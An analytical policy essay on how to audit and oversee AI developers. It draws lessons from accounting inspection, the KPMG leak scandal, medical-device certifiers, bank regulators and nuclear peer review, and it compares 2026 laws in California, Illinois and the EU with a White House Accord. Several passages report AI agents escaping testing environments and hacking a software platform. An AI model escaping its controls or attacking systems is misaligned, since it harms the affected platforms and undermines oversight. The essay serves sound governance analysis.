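In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the gradual introduction of inspections to study how they affected investors. They found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits once the board had begun inspecting a company's auditor. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though it can't show that the figures were more accurate.

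Inspection also drove auditors out of the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that left between 2001 and 2008. Those that left had generally been worse than those that stayed, so investors didn't lose much. AI has so few assessors that losing even two or three good ones would hurt.

However, the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rates were 26 and 20 percent. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors pick audits where they expect to find faults, but rates this high after two decades are a reason not to expect too much from inspection.

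China ended its refusal and gave the board access in 2022, after Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors. The board first examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious faults in seven. The threat worked because it was aimed at the auditors' clients. Under an AI law, regulators could similarly refuse to recognise audits by any assessor that doesn't let inspectors see its files.

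### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

In 2015 KPMG was doing worse in the board's inspections than its main competitors. It hired one of the board's inspectors, Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year. According to prosecutors, a senior KPMG partner told Sweet to remember where his pay cheque came from. Cynthia Holder left the board for KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, then leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017 to her.

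KPMG partners had staff secretly re-examine the audits on the 2016 list and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a partner who had been warned about an inspection reported the warning inside the firm, and KPMG told the regulators. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the scheme and over staff cheating on training exams.

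A made-up example shows why the lists were so valuable. Suppose a firm does 50 audits a year and inspectors examine five of them. Thorough work costs an extra $200,000 per audit, and each careless audit that inspectors find costs the firm $3 million. If the firm doesn't know which five they will choose, each careless audit costs it $300,000 on average (a tenth of $3 million), so it does better to be thorough on all 50. If it knows, it can be thorough on only those five, save $9 million on the other 45, and get the same spotless inspection results.

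By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this was an unusually clear attempt at capture, with documents and guilty pleas to prove the intent. KPMG only had to hire from a small group of people who knew the board's plans, without changing the board's rules or leaders.

In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and a former KPMG partner of fraud. The convictions were later vacated because an appeals court ruled in a different case that a regulator's confidential plans aren't property under the fraud laws. A legislature that sets up inspections of AI auditors should therefore make it a specific offence to leak an inspection plan or use a leaked one.

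### The board in 2026

The board is financially independent of accounting firms but depends on politicians. The SEC replaced all five members in 2018 and removed the chair in 2021. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The proposal failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The chair left that July, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a former Ernst & Young partner, Demetrios Logothetis, to lead a largely new board. The board's 2026 budget is $362 million, about 9 percent less than the year before.

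None of this proves that the accounting firms captured the board. Its critics argued that it was expensive and duplicated the SEC's work, and they could have reached that view without the firms' influence. But the SEC's power to change the board's leadership and shrink its budget would make capture easier for a future industry with good political connections. An AI inspectorate would be better protected if its members had fixed terms and its funding came from a levy that a legislature doesn't have to renew.

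### The certified breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. For most of the 2000s it filled many of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. Throughout that time its implants carried the CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the EU.

PIP, in the south of France, got the mark through TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company it chose in 1997. European law left such checks to "notified bodies", private certifiers approved by a national government. A manufacturer could choose any suitable notified body in the EU and paid its fees. TÜV examined PIP's quality system and design documents, but the law didn't require it to test the implants themselves.

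TÜV visited the factory about eight times over the following decade, always with notice. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff removed the industrial silicone and the documents that mentioned it. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered them to hide it. TÜV didn't compare the company's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold, which could have shown that it was buying far too little.

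French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that many implants were rupturing. Ten years earlier, American inspectors had visited the same factory and listed 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. They were inspecting a different product, saline implants, so they didn't discover the silicone, but they showed that the factory had serious problems while it held a European certificate.

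In 2013 a French court convicted Mas of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison, though he stayed free while he appealed. Judges found TÜV's responsibility harder to settle. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, sued TÜV, and in 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had seen no such evidence. French courts disagreed for years, until the Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

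Under the European ruling, a certifier has to investigate only when it sees something suspicious, so it's safer for the certifier not to look very hard. A law on AI audits should therefore list the checks an auditor must always make, such as taking its own sample of the original logs.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. This is a clear improvement, though the interval recommended in 2013 was three years. The rule guarantees only one surprise visit during a fraud that lasts nine years.

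The EU also made it harder to qualify as a notified body, and too few organizations qualified in time. In 2023 it had to extend the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because manufacturers couldn't find a certifier with room for them. A government that makes AI audits compulsory before it has licensed enough auditors will probably also have to choose between delaying the rule and lowering the standard.

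### Banks that chose their supervisor

Before 2008, a company that wanted to run a savings bank in the United States could choose its regulator by choosing its charter. One option was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. If a large bank changed its charter to one under another regulator, the OTS lost that bank's fees.

Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank, supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's income. In an email, the head of the OTS called the bank's chief executive his largest constituent by assets. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but their superiors took no public enforcement action to correct its lending during those years.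 In September 2008 it became the largest bank ever to fail in the United States.

Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007, less than a year before it had to sell itself to avoid collapse. One such switch proves little, since a company can have good business reasons for a new charter. Marcelo Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) provides better evidence. It found that supervisors gave banks that had just switched to them higher ratings than similar banks they already supervised, as a supervisor would if it wanted to attract more banks. Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) studied earlier switches and found that banks often earned better returns and were no more likely to fail, so some do seem to have switched to a supervisor that understood their business.

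Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. It also stopped banks from switching charters while under a serious enforcement order, unless the old and new supervisors agree on a plan to deal with the problem. An AI law could easily copy this rule by requiring a developer to resolve an auditor's serious findings before hiring another auditor.

### The argument for licensed private verifiers

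The leading proposals for AI would give developers a choice of overseer too. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set target results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for its business. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version called private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. According to LawAI, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) in recent laws and bills are private regulators of this kind.

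The argument begins with the largely true claim that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules a legislature sets today may not suit next year's models. Private assessors such as METR have developed tests that most governments couldn't have written. But these assessors learned much of what they know through access that developers granted. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

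Emissions garages and rating agencies that faced more competition tended to be more lenient, although supporters also say that competition will lead verifiers to improve their methods. Medical certifiers competed for customers too. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant modelled on one withdrawn for safety reasons, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

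Hadfield answers that the government will set a minimum standard and take away the licence of any private regulator that misses it. The whole argument depends on this, but it is in some tension with the claim that officials know too little to write good rules for AI, since such officials may not recognise a bad verifier either. Supporters can reply that judging results is easier than writing rules, just as an official doesn't need to understand a vaccine's chemistry to count how many people fall ill.

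Counting incidents is a good way to judge verifiers when harms are common, but it works much less well when they are rare. Suppose developers under a good verifier each have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic incident per year, and those under a bad verifier have a 5 percent chance. Each verifier oversees three developers for five years. The bad verifier has about a 46 percent chance of a clean record ($0.95^{15}$), while the good one has about a 14 percent chance of at least one catastrophe ($1-0.99^{15}$). A government that judged them by results alone would often keep the bad verifier and learn of its mistake only after a catastrophe. To prevent catastrophes, the government has to inspect how verifiers work.

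A developer that can keep applying to new verifiers can get a certificate it shouldn't have, even if every verifier is honest. If each of five IVOs has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries them in turn has a 41 percent chance of getting it passed ($1-0.9^5$). A public record of refusals would help. The EU's AI Act requires certifiers to tell one another when they refuse an approval, and applicants to declare that they haven't also applied to another certifier.

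### What California's laws require

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, although LawAI's essay treats SB 813 as a failed bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, but the final version is much weaker than Fathom's model.

The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. In injury lawsuits, developers of certified models would have started with a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed both provisions (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An audit is now relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Without the presumption, developers have less to gain from finding a lenient certifier, but they also have less reason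 to hire a good one, since the bill doesn't require audits. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates to the developer it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

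SB 813 doesn't require the agency to inspect any audits. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and funding, and may redact parts of it. An IVO could describe excellent methods every year while doing careless work, and the agency would have no routine way to detect the difference.

The agency must also set up working groups on standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but their membership gives developers a formal role in deciding who may audit them. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to using state-approved verifiers while audit methods are still immature, and warned that the scheme's credibility would depend on the auditors' competence. The warning is fair, even though BSA's members may prefer fewer audits.

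AB 1405 requires auditors to register if they check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The requirement would probably cover an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It might not cover a technical test of a model's hacking ability, the kind of work today's assessors mostly do.

According to Mondaq (2026), registered auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Each audit report must explain the audit's limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the agency will have records to examine if it inspects them.

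The bill's rules on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as it progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The law that Newsom signed, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start job talks as soon as they finish. The earlier rule would have done more to discourage the sort of favours that rating analysts did for their future employers.

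AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report wrongdoing and lets the public report misconduct by an auditor. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. These provisions are useful, and KPMG's scheme ended because someone inside the firm spoke up. But a careless audit may go unreported because nobody knows that anything is wrong.

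Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order sets a date of 1 December 2027 for the registry, although Mondaq gives two different dates. The deadline for the IVO criteria is 1 May 2027.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
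| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

### How the other laws compare

Unlike California, Illinois makes audits compulsory. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed the law in July 2026 and that major frontier developers will need an independent audit every year. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, and certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require licensed IVOs to report to federal overseers.

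Article 31 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for notified bodies, which work much as they do for medical devices. They must be independent of the company they assess and of its competitors. They can't sell the company consulting services, and they need liability insurance. These rules apply to "high-risk" products, most of which companies can assess themselves, but not to general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office oversees.

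The table includes American company accounts for comparison.

| Law | Is an audit compulsory? | Who selects and pays | Main rule on independence | Who receives the findings | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | The fee can't depend on the result | No rule for audit reports | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | No | The audited company | No interest that could impair objectivity | The audited company | Government Operations Agency |
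| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The auditor must be independent | No terms in StateScoop's report | No terms in StateScoop's report |
| Connecticut pilot | No | The developer | No terms in LawAI's account | No terms in LawAI's account | The consumer-protection department approves up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer | IVOs need a licence | Federal overseers | No terms in LawAI's account |
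| EU AI Act, Article 31 | For a few high-risk products | The company that makes the product | No consulting for the company | The company; authorities learn of approvals and refusals | National authorities, or the European Commission if they fail to act |
| US company accounts | Yes, for listed companies | The audited company | Limits on consulting and on job moves | Investors | The PCAOB or the SEC |

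In all of these arrangements, the audited company usually selects and pays the auditor. American accounting differs from the others because a public body regularly inspects the auditors' files. If changing who pays is politically impossible, inspection is the most valuable thing a legislature can add.

### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's order also asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations by 16 November. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that day, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Hadfield, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) notes.

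The report proposes making the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests and assess developers throughout training and release. IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, so developers could no longer decide what the government learns. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters adds that the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, which would remove the auditors' main incentive to be lenient. The panel suggested this even though it included the best-known advocate of letting private regulators compete.

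One of the report's proposals could work against the others, because it would reward developers for spending less on audits. The proposal is to fund CalCompute, a public computing project, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. If the surcharge were 10 percent, a developer that cut its audit from $5 million to $3 million would save $200,000 on top of the $2 million. A levy on developers' revenue would raise the money without creating that incentive.

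The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The bill will show whether the state intends to employ people who can tell when an IVO should lose its licence.

### What it would take to inspect AI assessors

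Inspecting AI auditors would be a smaller job than the PCAOB's. An assessor such as METR publishes only a handful of major reports a year, so inspectors could examine every one, and a leaked list of chosen audits would be useless. Inspectors would still need to keep secret which parts of an audit they planned to repeat. For each report, they could rerun a random selection of tests on the saved model, check a sample of the logs and ask some interviewees whether the notes match what they said. Ten inspectors, at a full cost of $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year, less than 1 percent of the PCAOB's budget.

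Finding those ten inspectors would be harder than paying them. They would come from the same few organisations as the assessors' and developers' own staff, and could expect job offers from both. The KPMG affair suggests a ban of a year or two on inspectors joining an assessor they have inspected, so that any inspection plans they know about are out of date by the time they move. An inspectorate could also borrow specialists for particular cases from foreign institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

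Inspectors also need some independence from whoever funds the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one organisation to accredit and fund AI evaluators. This would separate evaluators from developers, but a body that has chosen and funded an evaluator may be reluctant to admit that it chose badly. A separate inspectorate would not have this conflict of interest.

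## Making audit findings count

The examiners' findings at Washington Mutual changed nothing, and the same could happen with a thorough audit of an AI developer. A law or contract therefore has to name who must respond to a bad finding, set a deadline, and specify what happens if they miss it.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, can't order anyone to do anything, but the transport secretary must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days, with either a timetable or reasons for refusing. A board of directors could easily adopt the same rule for an auditor's findings. The rule works well when honest experts disagree, but not against a company that is willing to refuse publicly.

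### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, recommends that regulators answer rule-breaking with a series of increasingly severe responses: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and revocation of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, escalates if the company doesn't cooperate, and eases off once it does. Punishing every breach would make cooperative companies defensive and lead them to hide their problems, while relying only on persuasion would let cynical companies take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the series as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

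The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it, and companies know this. Let $c$ be the cost of fixing a problem, $K$ what a sanction would cost the company, and $u$ the chance that the regulator imposes it. A company that cares only about money fixes the problem when

$$c < uK.$$

Suppose a repair costs an AI developer $60 million, and the regulator's only penalty is to ban the model. A ban would cost the developer $5 billion, but it would also anger millions of customers, so the developer puts the chance of a ban at 1 percent. The expected cost of a ban is therefore $50 million, less than the cost of the repair, and the developer leaves the problem alone. A $100 million fine that the regulator is 80 percent likely to impose has an expected cost of $80 million, so the developer makes the repair. Fines also make a ban more believable, because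 a regulator that has already tried them can defend the ban more easily.

Starting with the mildest sanctions takes time, which is a serious drawback when one failure could do irreversible harm. A developer that keeps poor logs can get a warning and a month to improve. But if an auditor finds that a model can escape its testing environment, the developer should have to stop the tests at once and raise any objections afterwards.

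### Giving outsiders the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the long relationships that make persuasion work also make capture more likely. Their remedy, tripartism, was to bring in public-interest groups. A group would receive all the information the regulator had, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. A company would then gain less by winning over an official, because the group could expose the deal or bring the case itself.

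Companies can capture these groups too, through donations, jobs or the flattery of being consulted. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that rival groups should be able to compete for the role, so that a group that became too lenient could lose it to a tougher one. This is a good answer where many groups could do the work, but few people outside the AI developers can interpret a monitoring system's records, and many of those who can depend on the same donors. A group could also be so hostile that companies told the regulator only what they had to.

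The Clean Water Act, an American environmental law, offers a workable compromise. Citizens can sue a polluter, but they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case. California's SB 53 instead lets only the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its safety framework, so enforcement depends on the attorney general staying interested.

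### How nuclear operators policed one another

The strongest case for industry-funded oversight comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies with no connection to the plant faced new regulations and public hostility, and they realised that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, studies what followed.

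By the end of 1979 the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other operators. The team watches the plant at work for about two weeks and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. Rees concluded that INPO had done much to make the plants safer, even though the industry funds it through fees, governs it and lends it inspectors. By most of the tests in earlier sections, those ties should have made it lenient.

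He attributed this largely to peer pressure. At a yearly meeting, INPO's head showed the chief executives the latest rating of every plant by name. An executive who might have left a regulator's letter to his lawyers had to sit among his peers while they saw that his plant was one of the worst. The operators' mutual insurer also required them to belong to INPO and considered its ratings when setting premiums. The operators owned that insurer, so they would share the cost of one another's accidents.

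Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. By Rees's account, INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant whose managers ignored their peers. Japan's operators also reviewed one another before Fukushima, but their regulator was too close to the industry to pose that threat.

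INPO doesn't publish its plant reports, arguing that engineers wouldn't admit mistakes so freely in public, although NRC inspectors can read them on site. Critical Mass, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, sued for other INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted such groups to have almost exactly this information. People living near a badly rated plant couldn't find out its rating, although the plant's competitors could.

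The safety data are encouraging but don't show how much INPO contributed. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Plants ran at 56 percent of capacity in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and operators gained experience. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. Commercial incentives may also have helped. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety didn't worsen when utilities sold reactors to independent companies, and by some measures improved.

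Fewer shutdowns don't prove that a rare disaster has become less likely, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO's evaluations had missed it. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

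An incident involving one AI developer can harm the others to some extent, as the Hugging Face attack did when it brought demands to regulate the whole industry. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity to local customers who had no alternative supplier, so they could share their mistakes and lend one another engineers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. OpenAI could hardly let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks in its laboratories, and Anthropic might gain customers from an OpenAI scandal.

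An AI version of INPO would also need to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling and warned against housing it in the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. The industry still set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

### The White House Accord

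The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 resembles INPO without the NRC. President Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
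2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord therefore names who should act on a bad finding, but it sets no deadline for a repair and no penalty for failing to make one, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, as Eastland notes.

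On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to agree on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

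The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But their order is awkward, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and the board's review is due the same day as the standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already have assessors inside, but at a company starting from nothing, the first review could confirm little more than that the team and the auditor exist.

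Under the Accord, a company can pay its auditor directly. It can also choose the auditor, because the government neither appoints nor approves one. The Accord wouldn't rule out Desai's example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then gives the same controls a favourable report. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the audit, so the public may have only the company's word that it passed. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that there is no single testing method and that the signatories will meet among themselves to develop standards.

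Attention to safety pledges can fade quickly. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and others made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, including outside security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. No one could compel the companies to answer, though silence doesn't prove that a company abandoned its commitments, and there was evidence of real progress on some of them.

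The board committee may matter more than the signatories expect. American directors can be personally liable if they ignore clear warnings about a central risk to the company. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety, and in 2021 the two sides settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Directors of an AI company who receive a written warning from an auditor will find it hard to claim ignorance later. However, such a suit compensates shareholders rather than the public, and a company could weaken it by keeping bad news out of the written report.

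### What the European Commission can do

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate. The AI Office can request documents, then evaluate the model, then ask for changes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93*, it can ask the company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which is close to the persuasion at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

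Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, refusing it access to a model or failing to carry out a measure it requested. The Commission can therefore punish obstruction without first proving that the model was unsafe. This power is valuable because a company with something to hide might otherwise prefer a small penalty for silence to a large one for the underlying fault.

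So far the Commission has stayed near the bottom of the pyramid. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had recorded and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

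In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The companies could fight such a case by arguing, as some lawyers do, that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts agree with the official, withdrawing a product wouldn't affect a model that the company never put on sale. Politics could also deter the Commission, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In the formula above,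 $K$ is now large, but nobody yet knows $u$.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California went from investigation to lawsuit in about three months. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

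The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it removed their safeguards and ran them in an environment it should have known was flawed. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and thwarting the investigation. It claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

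OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for disclosing incidents (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that he also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled, and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

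The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it didn't need an AI audit law to sue. Such laws could give even the White House Accord some indirect force. If a signatory told customers that it complied with the accord while leaving its auditor's warnings unanswered, a state might sue it for deception. But companies might respond by promising less.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements that reached the public, the total could be enormous. In 2022,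 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants.

Court orders and evidence may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring. He also said that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this. A settlement should therefore include a published statement of facts.

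Some of the state's best evidence came from OpenAI itself, including the figure of more than 80 losses of control. To avoid discouraging other developers from reporting, California could ask for much higher penalties for the incidents OpenAI concealed than for those it disclosed promptly.

| Step | European Commission | California attorney general | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Formal requests, with fines for misleading answers | Subpoenas, and discovery in court | No power |
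| Agree on repairs | Structured dialogue | Settlement | Left to the board committee |
| Impose a financial penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Through a court: $2,500 per violation in this suit, up to $1 million under SB 53 | None |
| Order changes | Yes | Through a court | None |
| Take a model off the market | Yes | Only if a court orders it | None |

### When passing an audit brings legal protection

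A government can also reward good findings. SB 813 does this mildly by making an audit relevant evidence in court. The bill's first version also offered a presumption of reasonable care, but this was removed.

In financial regulation, official recognition can make a rating more valuable, whatever the quality of the opinion behind it. American rules let many investors hold certain bonds only if an officially recognised agency had rated them highly enough. In February 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) that, after the recognition, a Dominion rating one notch better than the other agencies' cut a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points. The effect came from cases where Dominion was the more generous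 agency. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings before the recognition, so its new legal status was what made its approval more valuable.

The same thing could happen with AI audits. Let $B$ be the value of legal protection to a developer, $p$ the chance that an auditor passes it, $f$ the auditor's fee and $r$ the cost of the repairs the auditor demands. The developer gains

$$pB - f - r.$$

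Suppose full protection is worth $50 million.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 90% | 99% |
| Fee | $5 million | $2 million |
| Repairs demanded | $20 million | $1 million |
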